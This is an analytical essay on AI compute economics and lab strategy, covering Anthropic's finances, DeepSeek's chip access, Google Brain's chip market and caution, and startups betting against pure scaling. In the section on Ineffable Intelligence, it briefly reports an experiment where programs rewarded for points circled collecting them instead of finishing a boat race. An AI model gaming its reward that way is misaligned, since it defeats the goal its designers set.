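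Revenue per dollar of compute is the main ratio to track, and Anthropic says it is focused on improving it. In the second quarter the ratio was about 2.1, based on $11.6 billion of revenue and $5.6 billion of compute spending. If compute and infrastructure spending was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, as You reports, the ratio fell to about 1.7. The two spending figures may not cover exactly the same costs, and a change over one quarter doesn't establish a trend. But revenue growth did slow, from nearly 150% in the second quarter to 45% in the third.

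Customers may also decide they are paying too much. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Altman called companies' concern about the cost of AI "the most fair criticism of AI so far". A laboratory could lower its prices in response, a risk Anthropic mentions in its filing, but each unit of compute would then bring in less revenue.

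Anthropic's suppliers are another source of risk. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent it computing power, own part of it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its plans from its orders. It has written software to spread work across several kinds of chip, and is starting to lease data centres through other partners for $125.2 billion over five years. It has also agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX.

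It has kept more control than OpenAI did in 2019. After the share offering, the cofounders will have 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders in general, and business partners own most of the non-voting shares. A laboratory with fast-growing revenue can evidently get better terms than OpenAI could with a game-playing program and a plan.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

On November 5, ten days after Anthropic's filing, the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%. That left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip companies did worse, with the PHLX index of their shares losing a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

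Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the fall in tech stocks to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the building of data centres. These worries were not about whether larger models work better, but a fall in share prices can still force a laboratory to scale more slowly. If investors value a company at $1 trillion, it can raise $50 billion for chips by selling shares worth about 5% of the company. At half that valuation, it has to sell about 10% to raise the same amount.

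The companies that build the data centres are under financial strain as well. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that the boom had pushed Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta into negative free cash flow. This means they spent more on buildings and equipment than their businesses brought in, and had to draw on savings or borrow to cover the difference. Both are very profitable and can do this for some time. But Alphabet supplies Anthropic with both compute and capital, so if it had to cut back, Anthropic could lose some of each at once.

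### DeepSeek and the limits on chip exports

Some organisations have the money but can't buy the chips. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using machine learning. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), a paper by its engineers, describes a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. High-Flyer had bought chips at this scale before October 2022, when the US government stopped Nvidia from selling the A100 and the newer H100 to China.

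After the US government banned sales of the H100 to China, Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese buyers, a version that exchanged data with other chips more slowly. A year later the government banned that too. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind R1, on 2,048 H800s. This took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or around 57 days if all the chips ran continuously. Its engineers designed much of the training around the slow connections between chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his problem was chip bans, not money.

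High-Flyer bought its chips before anyone could have known what a Chinese language model would be worth. The purchase gave DeepSeek access to chips that a company founded two years later could not have bought legally at any price. This case weakens the advice to wait for cheaper hardware, because that advice assumes the hardware will still be on sale.

### Universities and the Allen Institute

In explaining why OpenAI needed a cluster, Sutskever wrote that an academic laboratory could compete with Google until engineers learned to join chips together for a single experiment. After that, a group needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger to stay competitive.

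Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked 50 researchers at 35 institutions what computing hardware they had, then measured what such hardware could do. With careful settings, four A100 chips could reproduce Pythia-1B, a public language model with about a billion parameters, in 18 days. Its developers had used 64 chips for three days, so the reproduction took well under half the chip time.

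Training Pythia-1B on about 300 billion tokens took about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations. At the same speed, the four chips would need more than eight years to train GPT-3 and nearly 14,000 years to train Grok 4, even if the models fit into memory. University groups can run the small experiments that scaling laws depend on, but they can't check whether the results hold at the sizes that matter to a large laboratory.

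Not every academic sees compute as the main constraint. In CSET's 2022 survey, respondents were more likely to say they would spend extra money on people than on compute. However, the survey predates ChatGPT, and researchers tend to choose questions they have the equipment to answer, so someone who gave up training large models years ago may report having enough chips for their current work.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit founded by Microsoft's cofounder Paul Allen, sits between the universities and the companies. It trains its own language models, called Olmo, and publishes them along with their training text and code. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million for a project the institute leads. Anthropic spent about that much every three days on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, for a total of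 $9.7 billion. The institute's main funder has turned towards applied work, so the institute can't count on it to pay for ever larger general-purpose models. A non-profit can keep scaling only while its donors are willing to pay for it, and OpenAI's founders had a similar fear in 2017.

### Whether copying can make up for less compute

An organisation with a tenth of its rivals' compute might still keep up by using it more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines this possibility, starting from the observation that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A method narrows such a gap only if it helps the smaller organisation more than the larger one. If both become three times as efficient, the larger one still has ten times as much effective compute.

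The smaller laboratory could try to invent better methods. Its scarce compute gives it a reason to take risks, because a failed experiment with an unusual design costs it less than it would a company with much larger training runs. DeepSeek produced several clever ways to save compute. But inventing methods requires experiments, which themselves use compute. Some inventions, including the transformer, also save more compute at larger scales, so they help the bigger laboratory most. The bigger laboratory can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek.

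An organisation with little money or few chips could copy methods that others have found. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and that o1 took perhaps ten times as many, though the o1 figure is speculative. But an organisation that copies still has to work out what the leader did and then train a model, and the leader moves on in the meantime. Large laboratories also copy small ones, especially those that publish their work.

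Epoch AI thinks the most promising approach is to train on the answers of a rival's model, which is usually called distillation. DeepSeek showed how this works by training small public models on R1's output. The table gives each model's active parameters (those it uses for each token) and its scores on three tests. AIME and MATH contain competition maths problems, and GPQA contains difficult science questions with four options each.

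| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model kept most of R1's score on MATH but did little better on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing. Judged on MATH alone, distillation would seem to have closed the gap. Epoch AI therefore puts little weight on single benchmarks. From a wider range of evidence, it guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. That evidence includes the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of how it was trained.

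If the leaders' training compute rises fivefold a year, a tenfold gap equals about 17 months of growth. If distillation makes the smaller laboratory's compute go three to five times as far, the remaining gap is five to nine months. This rough calculation assumes that the saving applies to every ability and that leading companies keep selling access to their best models. They could stop, or sell only to selected customers, which would widen the gap again.

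Epoch AI concludes that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, but says that its evidence is limited and that a breakthrough could change this. It expects export controls to keep Chinese companies from closing the gap over the next two or three years and is much less certain after that. Some of these companies may not need to close it, because a laboratory can support itself by selling cheap, adequate answers without ever training the largest model. Chinese models are already among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose between many companies' models.

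## How research philosophy and management decide between scale and new ideas

Google had enough money and chips to build GPT-3 but didn't. Its researchers had invented the transformer, it designed its own AI chips, and in 2017 Ilya Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had more than 100 times as many GPUs as OpenAI.

Accounts from people who worked at Google best support a management explanation for what held it back, which is that nobody at Google Brain could easily give one project a large share of the chips. Google also kept its chatbots from the public to protect its reputation and its search business, though this explains slow releases better than slow training. Leaders' doubts about scaling probably mattered too, but outsiders can rarely document what an executive believed. By contrast, managers at Meta and Microsoft directed researchers towards large training runs in 2025 and 2026,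 and some of the researchers left.

### Branwen's view from outside

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen explained the inaction of Google's two laboratories differently. Branwen called Google Brain "entirely too practical and short-term focused" for such expensive speculation. It had built GShard, a very large model that uses only some of its parameters on each piece of text, but Branwen thought this was mostly because it hoped to use something similar in Google Translate.

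On Branwen's reading, DeepMind held the weak scaling hypothesis and expected to copy the mammal brain part by part. On this view, researchers could scale up each part, so a system as capable as a rat would be most of the way to one as capable as a person. In the meantime, DeepMind improved its programs step by step on sets of video games and simulated 3D tasks. It spent heavily on compute only once it had a method that could solve a hard problem, as with its game-playing program AlphaZero. Because Google funded DeepMind, it didn't need to commit everything to one idea.

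Branwen argued that OpenAI had much less to lose if scaling failed, because it could never have beaten DeepMind by using DeepMind's own approach. Suppose two laboratories each have 100 to spend and agree that a large run has a 20% chance of returning 400, or 80 on average. Ordinary research returns 110 on average at the established laboratory but only 40 at the newcomer, which mostly repeats what larger rivals are doing. The run is the better choice for the newcomer but not for the established laboratory, although they hold the same view of scaling.

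David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI and later ran Google's work on large language models, remembers OpenAI's position in much the same way. In *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, he says part of his job at OpenAI was to explain why it was more than a smaller Google Brain. His answer was to concentrate on a few very large bets, whether or not the methods were new.

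Branwen was an outsider who relied on papers and public comments, and he hedged his account with "as far as I can tell". The account fits DeepMind better than Google Brain, where researchers had considerable freedom to ignore short-term uses. One former Brain researcher had worked on machine learning for smell. In *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), published after Google laid him off, he estimated that Google Brain and similar company laboratories each paid hundreds of people to do pure research.

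Google Brain had also been testing larger models. In October 2019, seven months before OpenAI announced GPT-3, Google published T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, about seven times as many as GPT-2. According to OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, T5 took about a tenth of the compute that GPT-3 would use. At least one of Google's best-known researchers wanted to scale much further.

### How Google Brain divided its chips

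In Google Brain's early years, researchers could get more computing power by asking for it. Oriol Vinyals, who joined in about 2012, recalls that when his team ran out, Jeff Dean, one of Brain's founders, would double their capacity by changing a number on an internal website. Dean and Vinyals tell the story in The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, where Dean adds that exponential growth eventually ended this practice.

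By the time Luan arrived, Brain was dividing its chips through an internal market. Researchers received credits and used them to buy chip time at prices set by supply and demand. Luan told Latent Space that anyone who wanted to run a giant job "had to convince like 19 or 20 of your colleagues not to do work".

Such a system makes a large run unlikely even when most people support it. If a run needs the credits of 19 colleagues and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all agree is about 14%. Each colleague also has a personal reason to refuse, because they would have to stop their own experiments while the people leading the large model got most of the recognition.

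Luan thinks Google should have given half of its AI chips to Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, who had been talking about a model with a trillion parameters since 2017. While OpenAI was training GPT-3, Luan woke up every day worried that Shazeer would get there first. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, describes a memo in which Shazeer predicted that language models would come to use most of the world's computing power. According to the firm, key decision makers at Google mostly ignored or even laughed at the memo.

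Luan's evidence is strongest for the period after GPT-3. He was at OpenAI while it trained that model and left Google in January 2022 to start a company, so he saw the chip market mainly while Google was trying to catch up. His account also flatters OpenAI's management, which he was part of. Half of Google's chips might not have been enough for Shazeer, who would also have needed engineers, training text and a working recipe.

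Dean's account supports Luan's view that Google had spread its chips too thinly, although Luan described divisions between individuals and Dean described divisions between teams and between Brain and DeepMind. Dean recalls writing a half-page memo arguing that it was "silly" for Google to split its people and compute between several efforts to build powerful general models. He was a senior leader of one of these efforts and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the waste. He told Fortune (2024) that merging Brain with DeepMind let Google "pool the compute" for one large model.

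This doesn't fully replace Branwen's explanation, because Google's leaders could have overruled the market, and an executive who was sure that scaling would work had every reason to. The market may have lasted because no one with enough authority was that sure, which would make it partly a result of doubts about scaling. The market also had advantages when nobody knew which idea would win. The former Brain researcher credits the laboratory's bottom-up culture with breakthroughs including the transformer, and a manager who had given half the chips to whichever project looked most promising in 2016 would probably have chosen something else.

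### Careers that depended on new ideas

For some time, Google also tied researchers' promotions to recognition from outside the company, according to *Why did Google Brain exist?*. Its author found it amusing that a committee of senior researchers could not judge for itself whether their colleagues' research was important. Such a rule gives ambitious researchers a reason to work on what other researchers admire, which in the years before GPT-3 was mostly new methods.

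Luan saw that researchers could expect little credit for scaling up a known method. When he was helping Alec Radford finish the GPT-2 paper, the section describing the model was about a paragraph long, because the model was an ordinary transformer. The two predicted that the field's senior figures would hate the paper and complain that it had "no novelty".

A large project also divides credit among more people. The transformer paper has 8 authors and the GPT-3 paper has 31. Someone who made a small but essential fix to the training software may struggle to show a promotion committee what they did. Luan says much of what people learn from large runs is never published and wouldn't look like a normal academic paper if it were.

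Outside recognition can also encourage scaling. Once the GPT-3 paper had won its award, a researcher at Google could expect admiration for building something similar. So the promotion rule would have discouraged people from going first much more than from following. That fits the timing at Google quite well, but the evidence is a few people's memories. Nobody has published figures comparing the careers of Google researchers who worked on large models with those of their colleagues.

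### Why DeepMind is a different case

The chip market and Google Brain's promotion rule don't explain what DeepMind did. The former Brain researcher describes DeepMind's culture as top-down and expected it to clash with Brain's after the merger. DeepMind had organised large teams around single goals, such as beating the best human players at Go. Its leaders could have chosen to build a giant language model in 2019 without getting 19 researchers to agree.

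Branwen's explanation is therefore more plausible for DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a longtime research leader there, says in The Transcript Desk's transcript that AI research used to be much more academic and that exploration mattered more than how a team was organised. In the same conversation, Vinyals, who had moved from Brain to DeepMind, says researchers once tried to specify in advance how objects should stay consistent in a generated video. More scale and more varied data solved much of the problem, which he says would have seemed almost impossible a few years ago. The earlier approach resembles the belief Branwen attributed to DeepMind, that researchers would have to design each ability, although this is one person's view of video models.

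DeepMind also changed course quickly. It began training Gopher about six months after the GPT-3 paper, while Google Brain did not announce PaLM until April 2022. A central decision can redirect a laboratory much faster than a negotiation among researchers. But the Gopher date marks the start of training and the PaLM date an announcement, and PaLM used roughly four times Gopher's compute, so the gap may reflect the size of the projects as much as how the two laboratories made decisions.

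### What Google risked by releasing a chatbot

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Dean told a staff meeting that Google had more reputation to lose than a startup if its models gave wrong answers, so it had to move more cautiously. Three years later, Google's cofounder Sergey Brin said at Stanford University that Google had not taken the transformer seriously enough or invested enough in scaling it, and had been too scared to release chatbots because they say stupid things.

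Google's search business was another reason for caution. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, a SemiAnalysis article (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), reports that DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT but could not release it because the company feared disrupting its core business. A company in this position can be right to hold back until a competitor launches, and then right to launch quickly itself. Suppose a chatbot would bring in 20 a year and cost 15 to run, but would take 10 of revenue away from search. A startup that launched it would make 5, while Google would lose 5. Once the startup has launched, Google loses the 10 whether or not it launches its own chatbot, so launching would leave it 5 better off if it could still earn the 20.

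Fear of releasing a model is a weaker explanation for not training one. Google could have trained a model as large as GPT-3 and used it privately, as DeepMind did with Gopher for a year. But a company that can't sell a model openly gains less from building it. If a training run costs 100 and caution cuts the payoff from 400 to 200, the run needs a 50% chance of success to break even, up from 25%. Google's hesitation about training may therefore have come partly from its hesitation about releasing products.

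Google also lost researchers because of its caution. *Why did Google Brain exist?* says that researchers were leaving Brain largely because they felt Google was holding back groundbreaking work. It interprets Google's $400 million investment in Anthropic as a sign that executives were hedging their bets on their own laboratories.

### Competition for chips inside Google in 2026

Competition for chips continued after the two laboratories pooled their compute, because Google also sells computing power to other companies. Kan and colleagues estimate that Anthropic will buy more than a fifth of the AI chips Google ships between July 2026 and the end of 2027, on top of those it rents. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, has described selling to a rival in this way as natural for a "platform company".

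Kan and colleagues blame a lack of conviction. They think a company that expected to build transformative AI would have kept the chips for its own researchers. But in August 2026 they also put Google's chance of returning to the frontier at zero. Gemini 4 soon proved that forecast wrong, which should lower confidence in their explanation.

Their own estimates suggest a simpler reason for the sales. Gemini was bringing in about $12 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, and they expected Google's cloud business to be making nearly $200 billion a year by the end of 2027 from selling chips and hosting other companies' AI. Google supplies Anthropic and owns part of it, so Google profits whether Gemini or Anthropic wins. An executive who believes in scaling but isn't sure which company will do it best could reasonably sell some of the chips.

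Google has since placed Gemini more directly under its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. On August 5, 2026, Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day management of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Kavukcuoglu took over the laboratory and now reports to Pichai, who still has to weigh the laboratory's needs against those of cloud customers.

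### The end of Microsoft's AI Frontiers group

*The End of AI Frontiers* (Langford, 2026) describes how a company that favours scaling can push out people who work on new ideas. The machine-learning researcher John Langford and several colleagues set up AI Frontiers inside Microsoft Research in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. They thought a single researcher with a clever idea could no longer compete, because that person would finish late and could not build strong enough versions of existing methods to show that the new idea was better.

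AI Frontiers grew to about 50 people. Some worked on agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, while Langford and others in New York looked for better ways to design and train models. Compute was often a severe bottleneck. Langford also knew of at least four separate efforts within Microsoft to build software for training models, so even a supporter of new ideas could see the drawback of scattering people across small projects.

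In early September 2026 Microsoft moved the group into Microsoft AI, a much larger division whose leaders had come from the startup Inflection. Langford describes their philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research". Most of the effort went into obtaining, making and refining training data, and he could not get his innovations used or even seriously considered. He found places for his staff as best he could, then left. He says the other founding leaders of AI Frontiers seem to have reached a similar conclusion.

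Microsoft Research presents the move differently. EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026) cites a Microsoft Research web page stating that the group has joined Microsoft AI and will continue its research on agents and models there. Both accounts could be accurate, because the agent work may continue even if Langford's kind of research does not. But Langford lost the dispute he is describing, and Microsoft AI's leaders have not given their side in similar detail.

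Microsoft also has a practical reason to concentrate on large models. Ali Farhadi, who leads its Superintelligence team, told Foley (2026) in an interview for *Microsoft 2.5* that self-sufficiency is a long-term mission. His team builds Microsoft's own frontier models and adapts them to particular industries. A company that wants to stop depending on OpenAI's models has to match them first, usually most quickly by copying known methods.

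Work on data can also be a good use of researchers' time. In Patel and Han's experiments, better training text saved about three times as much compute as better model designs did. If that holds at larger scales, a division that puts most of its effort into data may be choosing the more productive research, even if Langford doesn't count work on data as research.

### Why managers prefer predictable returns

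Langford concedes that the business case for scaling is strong, because larger models do make better predictions and returns to scale are "far more predictable than returns to research". But he objects that managers who have to balance size against innovation often simplify the problem by giving up one of them.

Suppose a manager has $100 million. A larger training run will almost certainly return $150 million. The manager could instead fund ten research ideas at $10 million each, each with a 5% chance of saving the company $1 billion. The ideas return $500 million on average, but there is a 60% chance that all ten fail. A manager whose boss reviews the results every year may sensibly choose the larger run, even though research is worth more to the company. If the company funded 100 such ideas, the chance that all of them failed would be only 0.6%, so research that is risky for one team can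 be fairly safe for the company as a whole.

The comparison depends on the success rate, which is hard to know in advance. If each idea had only a 0.5% chance of working, ten ideas would return $50 million on average, half of what they cost. The manager would then be right to choose the larger run. Laboratories rarely publish a count of their failed ideas, so outsiders can't tell which success rate is more realistic.

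Langford's main evidence that research is worth funding is the Full Bandwidth Transformer, a design he helped develop. He cites experiments by the Chinese company ByteDance in which a variant seemed to match a model twice its size. He asks what it would be worth to halve the cost of training and running models when the industry's investments are approaching a trillion dollars. Even a 1% chance of halving a $1 trillion cost would be worth $5 billion on average.

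That figure is for the whole industry, though. A company that spends $50 billion would gain only $250 million on average from the same 1% chance, and its rivals would benefit too unless it kept the method secret.

The published savings are also less than half. EconoTimes reports that in Langford's paper, models with one billion parameters did about as well as ordinary transformers trained on roughly 50% more text. That saves about a third of the training compute if both designs need the same compute per token. The largest of these runs, on 400 billion tokens, used about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations by the usual formula, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's total. Grok 4 used about 200,000 times as much compute as that run. Only a series of larger and more expensive tests could show whether the saving holds at that scale. A manager who favours scaling can reasonably refuse to use the design in a large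 run before those tests, but refusing to pay for the tests is much harder to defend.

Langford considered returning to Microsoft Research but decided against it because he saw no way for work done there to reach real use. Someone with a new method needs both the freedom to develop it and access to a large model to try it in. He thought Microsoft's research organisation could offer him only the freedom, and that the division with the large models offered him neither.

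### Meta's attempt to connect research with large runs

Meta tried to close this gap in 2025 by giving a new task to FAIR, its basic research laboratory. FAIR had spent more than a decade on long-term questions, and its best-known leader, Yann LeCun, was a critic of scaling. In August, Alexandr Wang, Meta's new chief AI officer, told staff that FAIR's ideas should be used in the large training runs of a separate team, TBD Lab.

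After the disappointing release of Llama 4, Meta brought in new people and put more effort into large models. It invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired its founder, Wang. It also offered researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars to join, as Goldman (2025) describes in *I’ve spent the week at one of the world’s top AI research conferences*. Meta's leaders evidently blamed the execution of their plan more than the plan itself.

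Meta's arrangement gives researchers a team that has a large model and is supposed to use their work, which Langford lacked. The weakness is that this team will judge an idea mainly by whether it improves the next large model. It can easily adopt a change to the training procedure that saves 5% of the compute, but no team would take up a completely different kind of model that might need two years of work to match the current one.

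Meta's later decisions suggest that TBD Lab had priority over FAIR. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs across its AI division, including some at FAIR, but spared TBD Lab. The next month, LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company based on a different approach. It is harder to say whether the reorganisation worked as intended, because that would require knowing how many of FAIR's ideas ended up in Meta's large models and how much they helped.

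### How hiring and departures change a laboratory's beliefs

A laboratory can become more confident in scaling without anyone changing their mind. Suppose it has 50 researchers who believe in scaling and 50 who don't. It reorganises around large runs, 25 of the sceptics leave, and 20 of their 25 replacements are believers. The laboratory now has 70 believers and 30 sceptics. An executive who asks the staff for advice will hear much more support for scaling, although no one has seen any new evidence.

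Google Brain's bottom-up culture attracted people who wanted to choose their own problems, and some of those who wanted to build large products left. Shazeer left in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI, after Google declined to release a chatbot he had helped build. Google brought him back in 2024 to help lead Gemini, but he had left again for OpenAI by August 2026, according to Nolan.

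The departures are well documented, but their effect on research strategy is mostly inferred. People also leave because of pay, delays or managers they dislike. Dean, who had argued for pooling Google's compute, left in August 2026 to cofound Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Vinyals and two other prominent Google researchers went with him. Dean said that working outside a public company lets the team make choices that aren't purely in the company's financial interest. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply the computing power, so it can still profit if the new company's ideas work, without having to incorporate them into Gemini.

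## The case for strategies that do not rely on more compute

Since 2024, several well-known researchers have left large AI companies to start laboratories that look for new methods. They still want a lot of compute, and one laboratory plans to increase its supply tenfold within a year. But they doubt that a larger language model is the best use for it.

Critics of scaling may mean that extra compute no longer improves models, that it will never produce general intelligence, or that a small laboratory gains more by differing from its large rivals than by copying them. The falling loss of OpenAI's models and the company's mathematical results in 2026 count strongly against the first claim, although better methods probably explain much of that progress. Whether scaling will produce general intelligence is still open, and most researchers surveyed in 2025 doubted it. The argument about small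 laboratories is about competition, so it could be right even if scaling works perfectly.

### Sutskever and Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, who in 2017 had asked OpenAI for ten times as many GPUs, left the company in May 2024 and cofounded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him describing 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He said it was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

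According to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), a Chinese report on SSI, Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that more data, parameters and compute would still bring progress, but would be unlikely to repeat the fundamental leaps of the previous decade. He thought one basic problem was that models generalise much worse than people. They need far more examples, and cope less well with situations unlike those they trained on.

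Driving shows how much less practice people need than machines. A reporter for Transformer had to log 50 hours of supervised practice to get a driving licence in Florida, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 130,000 times as much driving. The comparison overstates the gap, because the reporter had already spent years watching how people and objects move, and Waymo surely didn't need every one of those miles to learn to drive. Even if the true gap were only a few hundredfold, a better way of learning could save a great deal of data and compute.

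OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly about three months after Sutskever spoke, which makes his end date for the age of scaling look premature. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially with practice, over ten playthroughs of a board game. One game is a narrow test, but these models came from large laboratories, so Sutskever's rivals may be making progress on the problem he left to work on.

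SSI is also buying compute on a large scale. In July 2026 Nvidia took a substantial stake in the company, and *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects the money to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (智东西, 2026) cites press reports that Nvidia invested $5 billion and an estimate from the data company PitchBook that SSI had raised $7 billion before the deal. SSI had no revenue, and LinkedIn listed 33 employees. Even $5 billion would cover only about a month and a half of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. SSI can't win by training the same kind of model at the same size, but it can give each researcher a great deal of compute.

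Outsiders have had little to judge SSI by because it published no research in its first two years. Nvidia said it had looked closely at SSI's confidential work before investing. That is some evidence that the work is promising, but Nvidia also profits when SSI buys its chips. In August 2026 a partner at a16z, one of SSI's investors, said he had access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year. He did not name the model, and others guessed it was SSI's. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported the same week that a product might be close.

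### LeCun and models of the world

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks language models are the wrong kind of system to scale. His new company, AMI Labs, is building world models, which predict how a situation will change, including in response to an action. A system with a good world model could simulate several actions before choosing one.

LeCun's design is called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. In a video of a car driving past a tree, a model that predicts every pixel has to predict how each leaf will move, which is hopeless and seldom matters. In JEPA, one network turns the visible part of the video into a list of numbers that summarises it, and another network uses this to predict the summary of a hidden part. Training reduces the difference between the predicted summary and the real one, so the summaries can leave out the leaves' movement and keep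 the car's. Training also needs a safeguard, because a network that gave every video the same summary would make every prediction correct without learning anything.

The best public evidence for the approach comes from V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, while LeCun still worked there. A robot using the model moved objects it had never seen before. Meta trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video, but needed only about 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it the effects of a robot's actions. Needing so little robot data supports LeCun's argument, though the amount of video suggests that his approach needs scale too.

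Critics reply that a language model can form its own world model. *Transformer* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small GPT model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The model developed an internal representation of the board and used it to choose moves. In a later study, a model gave almost perfect driving directions for New York, but its internal map contained impossible routes. Language models can evidently learn something about the world the text describes, but good predictions don't guarantee that what they have learned is accurate.

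Several other companies are pursuing alternatives. The table uses Transformer's figures, except for SSI.

| Company | What it is building | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| SSI | Safe superintelligence, by a method it has not disclosed | $7 billion, plus a reported $5 billion from Nvidia |
| AMI Labs | World models that predict summaries instead of pixels | Over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Systems that learn by trial and error without human data | Over $1 billion |
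| World Labs | World models, including interactive video | $1 billion in 2026 |
| Odyssey | General-purpose world models | $310 million in its latest round |
| Unreasonable Labs | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |

If the world model companies succeed, they will probably return to scaling. Oliver Cameron, who runs Odyssey, told Transformer that today's world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". To improve as much as language models did between GPT-2 and GPT-3, they would need far more data, ideally first-person video of everyday tasks. Such video is scarce, so startups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. AMI Labs' $1 billion would cover only about nine days of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending, so AMI Labs will need much more money if its method works best at Anthropic's scale.

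Ineffable Intelligence has a similar problem. Its founder, David Silver, led reinforcement learning at DeepMind and worked on AlphaZero, which beat the best chess programs without studying any human games. Silver wants systems to learn this way instead of starting with text. This fits Sutton's advice to rely on general methods that use computation, but it could be expensive, since AlphaGo Zero had already needed half as much compute as GPT-3. The approach may also be harder to make safe. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, points out that models trained on human writing pick up roughly normal human values, and a system that only pursues rewards doesn't start with those. In an early OpenAI experiment, programs rewarded for points in a boat race drove in circles collecting them and never finished.

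Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs argues that language models can recombine what they have stored but can't invent truly new concepts. His company says its platform proposed a strong, light and flexible sheet with a layered structure like a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's reporter and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced a design that they thought looked similar, though neither is an engineer. Scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades, so the example doesn't show that the platform went beyond what a language model had already stored.

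### Hooker on unreliable returns

Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between training compute and performance has become uncertain and keeps changing. Small recent models often beat much larger older ones, because researchers have found better data and better ways to train models after pretraining. Hooker cofounded Adaption Labs, which raised $50 million in early 2026 to build systems that keep adapting after training.

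One of her examples is that the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperformed Falcon, a 180-billion-parameter model released less than a year earlier. Llama 3 had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of the compute, because it trained on more text. By the usual formula, training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations for Llama 3, on about 15 trillion tokens, and about 3.8 × 10²⁴ for Falcon, on 3.5 trillion. Better methods let the smaller model beat Falcon, but more compute still improved results with those methods. Meta's 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, trained on the same amount of text, scored much higher than the 8-billion-parameter one.

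Hooker's claim that returns from more compute are unreliable is better supported. Researchers found smooth improvement on only 39% of the tasks they re-examined, and GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 both disappointed people who expected more for the money. Unreliable returns affect small laboratories most, because a company that can afford only one large run might lose everything if it goes badly, while one that can afford ten can survive a few bad runs.

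The price of using a model can fall even as spending on training rises, so falling prices do not necessarily mean that compute matters less. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million training a large model and another $5 million training a small model to imitate it. If the small model costs a tenth as much to run, customers may see prices fall by 90%, although the laboratory has spent $105 million on training instead of $100 million.

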